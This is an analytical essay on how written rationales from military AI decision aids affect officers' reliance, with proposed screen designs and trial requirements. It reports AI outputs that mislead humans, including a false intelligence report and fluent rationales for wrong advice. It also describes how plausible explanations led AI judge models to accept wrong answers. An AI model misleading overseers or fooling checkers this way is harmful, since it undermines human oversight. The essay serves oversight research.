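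Reporting from the 2026 war with Iran partly shows how AI output reaches officers. That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before forces were due to intercept and board the ship. Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account rests on four anonymous sources.

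Keating goes too far in calling the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias because, as Keating acknowledges, the CNN report doesn't establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. It's unclear whether the chatbot gave reasons or whether the analyst checked them, so the case can't count as evidence that explanations cause overreliance.

It does reveal a gap in the argument about displays. The officers who planned the boarding received an intelligence report backed by an analyst's authority. They would have seen an explanation from the analyst's screen only if the analyst had copied it into the report, where it would have looked like the analyst's own reasoning. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question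 where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing far less of where the data came from. A rule that makes sources traceable could help both the analyst and everyone who later reads the report, whereas a rule about what the aid displays protects the analyst at most.

In the other case, a US strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. Keating writes that outdated data in the targeting system probably led to the strike, and that Maven's role is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since upgraded the software to recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. Keating doesn't report what reasons, if any, the officers saw for choosing the target. But if the data were out of date, a rationale could have described them accurately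 and still been wrong about the building. An officer would then have needed to know how old the data were to suspect a mistake.

### If soldiers use good aids too little

Some readers will object that the argument covers only overreliance. If soldiers often reject sound advice, an explanation that makes them accept more advice, right or wrong, may do more good than harm. This objection has some support from the Israeli experiment, in which personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI, and from the students who refused to stake their pay on a better detector. Kahn and colleagues suggest that underuse gets less attention partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad, so a staff's rejection of a sound plan seldom leads to an inquiry.

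How far this reply succeeds depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount. Let V be the loss from rejecting a sound plan and L the loss from approving a flawed one. The explanation is then worth having only if

L / V < p / (1 − p)

For an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, the reply holds only if approving a flawed plan is less than four times as bad as rejecting a sound one. For an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit is nineteen times. Many logistics decisions would easily fall within these limits, because a late delivery is about as bad as a wasted lorry journey. Boarding a Chinese ship on false intelligence, which one of CNN's sources thought had almost started a war, would exceed both. The reply therefore holds for some aids but not others, and it would be hard to write a single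 rule for all military AI that distinguishes between them.

If officers underuse an aid because they doubt it, even though it has performed well in trials, their commander can also show them the trial results. That may raise acceptance as much as a rationale for each recommendation would, without making wrong recommendations more persuasive.

### Reasons for the inquiry afterwards

Lawyers and investigators need reasons too, and Kovite, a military lawyer, makes an unusual case for explainable AI on their behalf. Kovite argues that soldiers aren't very good at explaining their decisions, in reply to the usual complaint that software can't explain its decisions as a soldier can. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly switched the pictures before asking them to justify the choice. Participants noticed only a quarter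 of the switches, and those who didn't notice readily explained why they preferred a woman they had not chosen.

Kovite finds the same fault in the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. One of the gunship's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile, assuming that the crew had the right building. Software that could report how it actually reached a decision would give commanders a better basis for correcting mistakes.

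This is persuasive if the software can do that. A language model often can't, and its rationale resembles the justifications people gave for the wrong photograph. An inquiry would learn more from the data the aid used, with dates and sources, the software version, and a copy of what the officer saw, all of which can be logged. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to keep records, but a much weaker reason to show a written rationale to someone who is making a decision.

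Displaying rationales might even make it harder to hold people accountable. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that people wrongly regard decision aids as harmless because a human still decides, and that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight and accountability. A rationale on file would make a hurried approval look carefully considered. The specialists who later repeated an AI agent's arguments as their own show how hard it could be for an investigator to find out whose reasoning led to a decision.

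### Something to argue with

An officer who sees only "northern route recommended" has no reasoning to dispute. Kovite compares this to a driver who ignores the car's navigation system and ends up in a traffic jam. The driver assumes the system has bad information, without knowing whether it does, and would choose better if the system explained its recommendation. The convoy experiment is good evidence for this view.

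This seems to be the best reply to the worry about explainability rules, and it applies to legal duties as well as good planning. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Approval does little to provide that control if the person approving has no grounds to refuse.

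The reply supports giving officers reasons they can dispute, but a rationale can easily contain none. An officer can ask the engineers about a line on the bridge, while three paragraphs on woodland and surprise offer plenty to agree with. An explainability rule that didn't distinguish between the two would let the developer choose which kind to provide, though better wording could reduce this problem.

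### Trusting the test record

A more radical position is that the military should stop asking for explanations of AI outputs and rely on tested performance. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, because they had evidence that it worked. London would judge medical AI by whether researchers have verified its accuracy for a defined use.

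American rules already require some of this. Under the "reliable" principle, each AI system must have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic trials of weapons against adversaries who adapt, and further testing when changes to the system or its surroundings call for it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the department to report incidents and share safety test results with Congress.

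Test results have a major advantage over a rationale because they don't make the aid look better when it is wrong. They can also show the conditions in which the aid is less reliable. An officer who learned that the planning aid had chosen a usable bridge in 95 per cent of trials on dry ground, but in only 60 per cent after floods, would have good reason to call the engineers after a flood, even without reading the aid's rationale.

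But a military decision aid is much harder to test than a headache remedy. Enemies change their methods once they learn how an aid works, and there is no known right answer to check a plan against. Detecting rare failures also takes a great many trials. Even if an aid made no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an aid that makes thousands of recommendations in a campaign could produce dozens of errors.

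An average also can't show which of today's recommendations rests on a bad record. An aid could pass every trial on current data and still recommend a school as a target if its database listed the building's former use. Test results can justify fielding the aid and show officers the conditions in which it tends to fail, but someone still has to see what a recommendation depends on and how old that information is to catch an individual error.

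## Choosing which reasons to show, and when

The designer of the officer's screen has to decide whether to give reasons with every recommendation, which reasons to give, when to reveal them, and whether anyone besides the officer should check the plan. Experiments bear on all four decisions, though most used civilians and civilian tasks. Each option takes somebody's time or effort, and most can fail without lowering the officers' opinion of the aid.

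### Reasons only when the aid is confident

Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons only when the AI's confidence is above 85 per cent. They estimated the effect of this rule from the results of their experiment with medical students, but didn't test the rule itself. They assumed that 45 per cent of cases would pass the threshold and that the AI would be right in 91 per cent of those.

According to the abstract, the threshold adds 25 to 40 per cent more value than always showing reasons. In the detailed estimates, the threshold adds 3.8 points to accuracy and always showing reasons adds 3.2, an improvement of 19 per cent. Two other policies in the same table fit the abstract's range better. Giving reasons only to the weaker students adds 4.0 points. Giving them only when the AI is right adds 4.4 points, but this would require already knowing the answer.

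Even 3.8 points looks too high. In the figures behind these estimates, reasons add 6.0 points when the AI is right and cost 4.4 when it is wrong. If those effects are the same at every level of confidence, the threshold should add

0.45 × (0.91 × 6.0 − 0.09 × 4.4) = 2.3 points

The published estimate seems to omit the 0.45, so it counts a benefit from reasons in the 55 per cent of cases where students would see none. On the corrected figure, the threshold does worse than always showing reasons, because the AI would still be right in about 58 per cent of the low-confidence cases, and on these figures reasons help on average once the AI is right in more than 42 per cent of cases.

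The better argument for a threshold is that it prevents overreliance. Out of every 100 recommendations, the number that are wrong but come with persuasive reasons falls from 27 to 4. Hiding reasons in the low-confidence cases loses 1.9 points of accuracy when the advice is right and gains 1.0 point when it is wrong. Hiding them is therefore worthwhile if approving a flawed plan is at least about twice as bad as rejecting a sound one, which is surely the case when the flawed plan sends a column of tanks to an unsafe bridge.

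Showing reasons only when the aid's confidence is high still leaves the 4 recommendations in 100 that are wrong despite high confidence. Officers would soon learn when reasons appear, and might then treat any explanation as a sign that the recommendation is correct. The confidence figure may also be unreliable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high. Software with no record of the floods has no basis for lowering its confidence in the bridge. If it rated the northern plan at 87 per cent, the officer would see all three paragraphs.

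Cohen and colleagues tested a related idea on the data from their visual puzzles. They calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI was sufficiently more confident in its first choice than in its second, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent, but when the AI was wrong, the final answer would have been right less often, 31.2 per cent of the time instead of 37.5.

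A threshold saves officers reading time, but the developer has to keep checking the confidence figures against results. If recommendations above the threshold are wrong much more often than the figures imply, the aid is giving officers persuasive explanations for its worst mistakes.

Showing reasons only when the aid's confidence is above a threshold suits persuasive prose, but not facts the officer can check. The date of a bridge's last inspection, for example, is at least as useful when the aid is unsure as when it is confident.

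### Which reasons to show

The best reasons to show refer to something outside the explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent, while the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. This agrees with two earlier results, in which web links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and a few words about fog exposed bad advice to a convoy.

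For a planning aid, the equivalent is a short list of the assumptions a plan depends on, each with its source and the date someone last confirmed it. The list should include only assumptions that would change the choice of plan if they proved false, such as the one about the bridge but not the one about the woodland.

Arguments against the recommendation gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in the exam experiment, but they are harder to get right because a language model can produce objections that would fit any plan. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a more disciplined version that Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed in 2025, in which the software displays "defeaters", or specific grounds for doubting its output. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the data behind a recommendation, and a rebutting defeater is evidence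 for a different conclusion. In one medical example, a system that diagnoses a condition from a scan also displays laboratory results that point to another.

Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. For the river crossing, though, undercutting defeaters are more useful, because nobody has evidence that the bridge is unsafe. The staff only have outdated evidence that it is safe, and software that showed only reports of damage would display nothing. The paper is philosophical and includes no experiment on either kind. Jovchevski and colleagues also concede that too many defeaters could overload people or become a formality, which is a good argument for showing only the most serious one.

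A rival course of action gives the officer an alternative. The written reasons that worked best on the law school questions covered every option, which may be part of why they worked. In planning, the rival should come with its own critical assumption, because otherwise the officer compares a plan with a known weakness to one with no weaknesses listed.

The evidence for showing uncertainty figures is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, however, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In Sun's study, people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty were about as confident in their decisions, and reported relying on the AI about as much, as people who saw an explanation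 of its verdict or no explanation.

An uncertainty figure also loses much of its value when a fluent explanation accompanies it. When Khanna and colleagues added reasons to the AI's probabilities, the share of cases in which students gave too much weight to wrong advice rose from 63.5 to 76.2 per cent. Among students who saw a single diagnosis, the share was close to the higher figure with or without reasons.

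A figure is more useful if it comes with a cause the officer can look into. An officer can do little with "70 per cent" alone, but if the aid adds "because nobody has inspected the bridge since the floods", the officer can telephone someone to check the bridge.

| Shown with the plan | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the source report | Time to open and read it | Officers approve plans without opening the link |
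| Critical assumption, with date | A call, a patrol or a search of the files | Staff mark assumptions as confirmed faster than anyone could confirm them |
| Argument against the plan | More reading, and some unfounded doubt | Officers reject more sound plans but no more flawed ones |
| Rival course of action | Staff time to keep a second plan workable | The rival is always a plan nobody would choose |
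| Uncertainty figure | Regular checks of the figure against results | Officers accept everything above a certain number, including the errors |

Acceptance rates may not show whether explanations lead people to check less. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that recommends changes to hospital shift plans. Users welcomed its explanations, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. Neither the number of recommendations they accepted nor their confidence changed significantly. But eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that reading the reasons had replaced checking the plan. An officer may likewise study an aid's rationale instead of checking the map, even when the explanation does not change the decision.

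### After the officer has answered

A designer can also change when the reasons appear. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people at the moment of decision to make them think. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four.

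Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Others had to answer before seeing them, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives results, in per cent, for the first choice participants made, which was the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and reasons at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
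| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 points on this choice. On the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In cases the AI got wrong, people who were forced to think still did much worse than people who had no AI.

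Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with forcing. If we treat these rates as H and the rates for following wrong advice as F, d' rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing therefore seems to have made people warier and somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, although these figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

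According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their dislike was milder than this suggests. On a five-point scale, they rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. A more useful warning for buyers is that people who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

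The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy mental effort, forcing raised the share of complete decisions they got right when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent could be due to chance. Staff officers may enjoy mental effort more than most people, but probably not when they are tired on a night shift.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three obstacles, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first works best. Its practical advantage is that it leaves a record of what the officer thought before seeing the aid's advice. It also risks making officers underuse the aid. The Fort Sill students who judged each photograph first then relied too little on a good detector. Fluent reasons can still mislead people who answer first. Khanna and colleagues' students all recorded a diagnosis before seeing the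 AI's, and explanations still drew them away from correct diagnoses.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested what else might help people who have already answered. They recruited 400 people to answer two law school logic questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Each person answered alone, saw advice and reasons from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unaltered, and the other three saw it with one of these changes:

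- a sentence reminding them to verify the information
- highlights on words the model had been unsure of
- reasons that stopped short of stating the answer, so that readers had to work it out.

All three changes reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they tended to make people rely less on good advice too. On the logic questions, highlights and unstated answers both helped people keep their own answer when the advice was wrong, but only the reminder improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice. No change significantly improved that balance on the jar task, and none made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

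The measure of balance was the rate of accepting right advice divided by the rate of accepting wrong advice. This ratio can rise just because people become stricter about accepting any advice. If someone with a d' of 1 raises a neutral threshold by one standard deviation, acceptance falls from 69 to 31 per cent for right advice and from 31 to 7 per cent for wrong advice. The ratio doubles from 2.2 to 4.6, although the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong. People who saw the reminder did better than this, accepting more of the right advice as well as less of the wrong.

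It is still a weak basis for a military screen. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. Their participants saw it four times in about ten minutes, while an officer might see it hundreds of times in a campaign.

The highlights had the least effect on reliance, probably because they marked uncertainty about wording rather than about facts. The software coloured a word red if the model had given it less than a 37 per cent chance of coming next. A word can score low because several synonyms would have done equally well, and a false statement can consist entirely of likely words. For example, "The bridge will carry the tanks" might have no highlights even if it were false.

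Readers took significantly longer when the display did not state the answer. In some conditions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they chose well. Officers' stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether such a display works.

Training officers to look for faults beforehand may only make them warier. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had some participants correct the words an AI had highlighted in eight hotel reviews and say whether its verdicts were right. All 234 participants then did the main task with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Those who had done the exercise relied on the AI less, but no more appropriately. The AI had been wrong on half the practice reviews, so they had some reason to expect it to be less accurate in the main task than it was. A headquarters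 that trains its staff on the aid's most spectacular failures could easily produce the same result.

Recording a first answer takes as long as forming one, which may be seconds for a route and hours for a full plan. The record shows when the step has stopped working. If officers never change their first choice, they aren't using the aid, and if they abandon that choice whenever the aid disagrees, or always enter the first option on the list, the step has become a formality.

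### Whether another machine can check

If officers have too little time to check a plan, a developer may propose having a second model check it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, give good reason to doubt that this solves the problem. They showed 14 AI models pictures, including charts and medical images, along with questions about them and proposed answers, and asked whether each answer was correct. In the main set of 180 questions, 96 of the answers were wrong. The models saw each answer alone and also with several kinds of explanation.

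Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of the wrong answers. An ordinary justification cut this to 29.7 per cent, and a step-by-step rationale cut it to 28.6 per cent. The judges also rejected fewer right answers when given an ordinary justification, 12.6 per cent, down from 23.3 per cent without one. The average threshold c fell by about 0.4, while d' did not clearly change. Accuracy dropped by less than two points, so a developer who tested the checker on accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the change in how often judges rejected answers.

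The judges therefore behaved much like people whom explanations only persuade, with two differences. Text that looked like an explanation but had no specific content made them slightly stricter, and deliberately persuasive arguments misled them no more than plain ones did. But they still accepted answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36 to 39 per cent of the time when a plausible explanation was added.

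Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Models that anyone can download were affected most, and their rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. Telling the judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model. Newer models may resist better, but a buyer would have to test the particular checker.

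The simplest precaution is to give the second model only the plan and the source data, without the first model's rationale. Based on these results, the checker would then reject more plans but be no better at telling good plans from bad ones. Withholding the rationale also wouldn't help when both models lack the same information. If no database records the state of the bridge, both models could still favor the northern route, so their agreement is a poor reason to skip the call to the engineers. A checker that almost never disagrees with the aid is probably adding nothing.

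A second machine could instead question the officer. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "reflection machines", an idea that Haselager and colleagues developed for medicine. Such a program asks why the system made its recommendation, what other interpretations exist and what the system may have overlooked, without giving a verdict of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues would use it at the points in a military operation where someone has to make a moral judgement, but not as another layer of authorisation.

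They acknowledge that the idea doesn't suit decisions that officers have to make within seconds, and that compulsory questions can become a formality. Their remedy is a program that asks unpredictable follow-up questions and responds to the substance of each answer, which is plausible, but they report no trial of it. They also argue that people are unlikely to defer to a machine that only asks questions. But questions can mislead too. If the program asks about the woodland, the officer may spend the available minutes on that. Answers that become shorter and more alike from week to week would suggest that officers aren't taking the questions seriously.

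Procedural rules can undo any of these designs. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if people must write a long justification whenever they depart from a system's recommendation, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and the recommendation becomes the default. A headquarters should therefore ask for the same short justification whether the officer accepts the plan or rejects it. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite work by Skitka and colleagues, in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

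### The screen for the river crossing

These choices give the planning aid two screens. The first shows the map, the three courses of action and the intelligence summary, but no recommendation. The second opens only after the officer has picked a plan and named the one thing that would make it fail.

| Part of the screen | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Your choice | Northern route |
| Aid's choice | Northern route |
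| This plan fails if | The bridge cannot carry 70 tonnes |
| Evidence | Rated above 70 tonnes at last inspection, 2 March (link to the engineers' report) |
| Since then | Floods, 9 to 14 April. No inspection on record |
| If it fails | The column halts in the open, with the river in front of it |
| Next best plan | Southern crossing: three hours slower, does not use this bridge, fails if the ford is deeper than 1.2 metres (measured this morning) |
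| Decision | Approve / Approve if engineers confirm the bridge / Choose another plan |

The display keeps the three paragraphs of prose behind a button, because the decision would be the same even if their claims about woodland and surprise were false. It omits an overall confidence figure because the aid's confidence does not reflect the floods. It shows the inspection date with the flood that makes it out of date, as the convoy experiment suggests it should.

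The officer and the aid agree, which is when people are least likely to look further. A display that appeared only when they disagreed would not draw attention to the bridge. The middle option under "Decision" also matters here because it lets the officer keep a promising plan without treating its main assumption as a fact. If there is time for only one question from a reflection machine, it should be what the brigade will do if the engineers report that the bridge is closed.

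To use the screen, the officer has to make a first judgement, read a few lines and probably make a telephone call. If there are ten minutes to decide, the first judgement can be reduced to a single click, but the lines about the bridge should stay. The developer has more work to do, because the software has to identify which assumptions a plan depends on, find the latest evidence for each and match it against later events. All of that is harder than having a language model write three paragraphs.

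Some plans depend on assumptions that nobody can confirm in time. If the northern route also requires the enemy reserve to stay where it is for two days, the entry should read, "The enemy reserve stays in place until Thursday. This cannot be confirmed before the crossing." It should then give the first sign that the reserve has moved and the last point at which the column can turn back.

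## Testing a decision aid before calling the requirement met

The screen for the river crossing ought to help the officer, but nobody has tried it on one. Before an army buys the planning aid, someone has to write down what its reasons must achieve and how to find out whether they do. The obvious sentence for the contract is this:

> The system shall explain its recommendations.

If the requirement is only that the aid explain its recommendations, three paragraphs about woodland would meet it. A tester could ask for a route, see text under the answer and mark the requirement as met, without having an officer use the aid or including any wrong recommendations in the test.

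The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises that using AI is a design choice and should not itself be a requirement. The same goes for explanations. The commander needs officers who catch flawed plans, and a rationale is only one way of trying to get them. A better requirement specifies that result and leaves the design to the developer:

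The trial must compare officers who see the aid's recommendations with its reasons against officers who see the same recommendations without reasons. Officers who see the reasons must accept wrong recommendations no more often, and the aid meets this requirement if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excludes a rise of 10 percentage points or more. They must also be better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, with the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in d' above zero. If the reasons fail either requirement, the developer must replace or remove them. The government must supply serving staff officers of the rank and speciality that will use the aid, and they must work under the deadlines and workload of a brigade planning exercise. The test team must choose the cases and keep them from the developer. The version offered for service must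 produce every recommendation and reason, and nobody may edit them. The test team must report acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately, along with the decisions of officers who worked without the aid. A pass covers only the version tested. The developer must report any change to the model, its instructions, its data sources or the display, and the test team must decide whether to repeat the trial.

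Clause 7 lets an accurate aid enter service without reasons, which the one-sentence requirement would forbid.

The Department of Defense guidebook warns against comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they don't specify which humans, or whether to compare average or best performance. The draft requirement is also comparative, but it avoids most of this ambiguity because officers are randomly assigned to see the reasons or not, both groups judge the same recommendations, and the clauses specify which figures to compare.

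Official guidance offers no ready-made measure. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teams and calls for testers to consider whether users can recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour, which is close to what clause 1 measures. But the manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it doesn't cover a planning aid built on a language model.

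### The trial, step by step

1. Build the cases. The test team takes planning problems from past exercises, where the files show what the staff could have known, and runs the aid on several hundred of them. Experienced planners who have not seen the aid's reasons then mark each recommendation as sound or flawed.

2. Collect the wrong recommendations. The best ones are mistakes the aid made unprompted. If there are too few, the team can remove something from the aid's data, such as the report of the floods, and leave it in the officers' files. Nobody should ask the aid to argue for a bad route, because a defence written to order may not resemble the reasons it gives for its own mistakes.

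3. Save each recommendation together with its reasons, and hide the reasons from the comparison group. Asking the aid again without reasons might produce a different recommendation. When Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for predictions with three styles of explanation, the prediction changed with the style in 5 of 116 cases.

4. Assign officers at random to three groups. One sees recommendations with reasons, one sees the same recommendations without reasons, and one plans unaided. If the aided officers can revise a first answer, the unaided officers need the same chance. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway.

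5. Set the pressure. Deadlines should come from the logs of real exercises, and officers should have messages to answer while they plan. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for measurements under high workload or stress, and notes that a contract has to specify them. Officers also need the means of checking that they would have in service, including someone to play the engineers at the other end of a telephone. Without the telephone, a display that points to the bridge could hardly prove its worth.

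6. Withhold the results until the end. A staff seldom learns within a minute whether its plan was sound, and officers who keep discovering the aid's mistakes will become warier than they would be in service.

7. Record each decision, the plan the officer chose instead, the time taken, and every file opened or call made. An officer who rejects the northern route because of the bridge has caught the error. One who rejects it out of dislike for the aid has been lucky, and the acceptance rates can't distinguish the two.

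8. Report H and F separately, for the whole trial and for each stage of it. The small Munich experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the stages matter. Among people who worked in short sessions, their fitted trends put acceptance of wrong advice about 2 points higher with explanations in the first five cases and about 20 points higher in the last five. This may be noise, but a trial that stopped after five cases could not have found it.

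### How many officers

Suppose officers accept 40 per cent of wrong recommendations without reasons, and the test team wants to detect a rise to 50 per cent. It sets the usual 5 per cent significance level and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of judgements of wrong recommendations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50] / 0.10²

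The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The term in square brackets is how much yes-or-no judgements vary at the two rates, and the 0.10 is the size of the rise to detect. The result is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgements.

If each officer judges four wrong recommendations, 385 judgements might seem to require 97 officers. But one officer's judgements resemble each other, since some people accept nearly everything and others are hard to convince, so four judgements from one person carry less information than four from different people. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgements, the total has to grow by a factor of

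1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

Each group therefore needs 385 × 1.6 = 616 judgements, or 154 officers, rounded up to 155. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that should be checked in a pilot study. If it were 0.4, each group would need about 212 officers.

| Wrong recommendations per officer | Officers per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 385 |
| 2 | 231 |
| 4 | 154 |
| 8 | 116 |
| 16 | 97 |

Having each officer judge more wrong recommendations soon stops reducing the number of officers needed, and each group needs at least 77 however many they judge. By the same arithmetic, the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which groups of 25 people judged four wrong answers each, could reliably detect only a rise of about 25 points or more.

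A trial can fail to detect a real rise. With 155 officers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way. If F rose by 5 points in the trial, the interval would run from −2 to 12. A developer could truthfully report "no significant increase", although the true rise might be 12 points. Clause 1 therefore uses the top of the interval. An aid would pass only if the measured rise were about 3 points or less.

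If F is truly 40 per cent with or without reasons, a test with about 150 officers per group has an 80 per cent chance of passing clause 1. Tightening the limit from 10 points to 5 would require about 600 per group, four times as many. Clause 2 needs no extra officers if the improvement is large. If each officer also judges a few dozen right recommendations, 155 officers per group could detect a rise in d' of roughly a third, such as when F falls from 40 to 28 per cent and H stays at 80 per cent.

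Two groups of 155 make 310 officers, not counting the unaided group, and few armies could spare that many. Each officer could instead do half the cases with reasons and half without, in random order. About 155 officers would then be enough in all, because the trial would compare each officer's results with and without reasons. But an officer who learned from the reasons to ask about bridges might keep asking when the reasons are gone, which would make the reasons look less useful than they are.

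### What the errors cost

Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time and, in the trial, showing its reasons raises acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by 10 percentage points. In 100 recommendations, officers accept 9 more of the 90 right ones and 1 more of the 10 wrong ones, so accuracy rises by 8 percentage points.

V is again the loss from rejecting a right recommendation, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong one. The net benefit of the reasons is 9V − L, so they do net harm when L is more than nine times V, even though accuracy has gone up.

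The table applies this result to two aids, one that recommends supply routes and one that recommends strikes. V is 1 for both. The values of L are invented but plausible. A convoy on a bad road may lose three times as much time as one that needlessly took a slower road, whereas a strike on the wrong building kills people who should not have died.

| | Supply route | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from accepting one wrong recommendation (L) | 3 | 50 |
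| Gain from 9 more right recommendations accepted | 9 | 9 |
| Loss from 1 more wrong recommendation accepted | 3 | 50 |
| Net effect of the reasons | +6 | −41 |

The supply result also depends on the aid staying accurate. If floods cut its accuracy to 70 per cent, the same change in behaviour adds 7 right recommendations, a gain of 7, and 3 wrong ones, a loss of 9. The reasons that helped in dry weather would then do more harm than good.

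These costs also determine how strict clause 1 should be. When the changes in H and F differ, the reasons break even if

p × (change in H) × V = (1 − p) × (change in F) × L

For the supply aid at 90 per cent accuracy, a 10-point rise in F is worth accepting if H rises by more than 3.3 points, so the 10-point limit is reasonable. For the strike aid, a 10-point rise in H would justify a rise in F of at most 1.8 points. Ruling out a larger rise would take more than 4,600 officers per group, which no army will provide. The contract for a strike aid should therefore require a fall in F, with the whole confidence interval for the change below zero. If the reasons cut F from 40 to 30 per cent, about 140 officers per group would give an 80 per cent chance of meeting this requirement.

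The commander or the ministry should set L and V in writing before the trial, because anyone who sees the results first can choose a ratio that lets the aid pass.

### Errors that are too common or too obvious

Palod and colleagues made half of their AI's answers wrong because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect AI are right most of the time, which makes every display look good. That makes sense for comparing displays, but it doesn't predict well what officers will do with an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time. An officer who expects half the recommendations to be wrong has ten times as much to gain from checking each one as an officer who expects one in twenty to be wrong. F may therefore be much lower in the trial than in service, as Lyell and Coiera's review also suggests.

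A trial that matches the aid's real error rate needs many cases to include enough wrong recommendations. At 90 per cent accuracy, four wrong recommendations require forty cases. At ten minutes each, that is nearly seven hours of planning, so the trial would need at least two sessions. At 99 per cent accuracy, it would need four hundred cases. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar difficulty with training data. If a system has to work well in very rare events, data that match everyday conditions are not enough and may be counterproductive.

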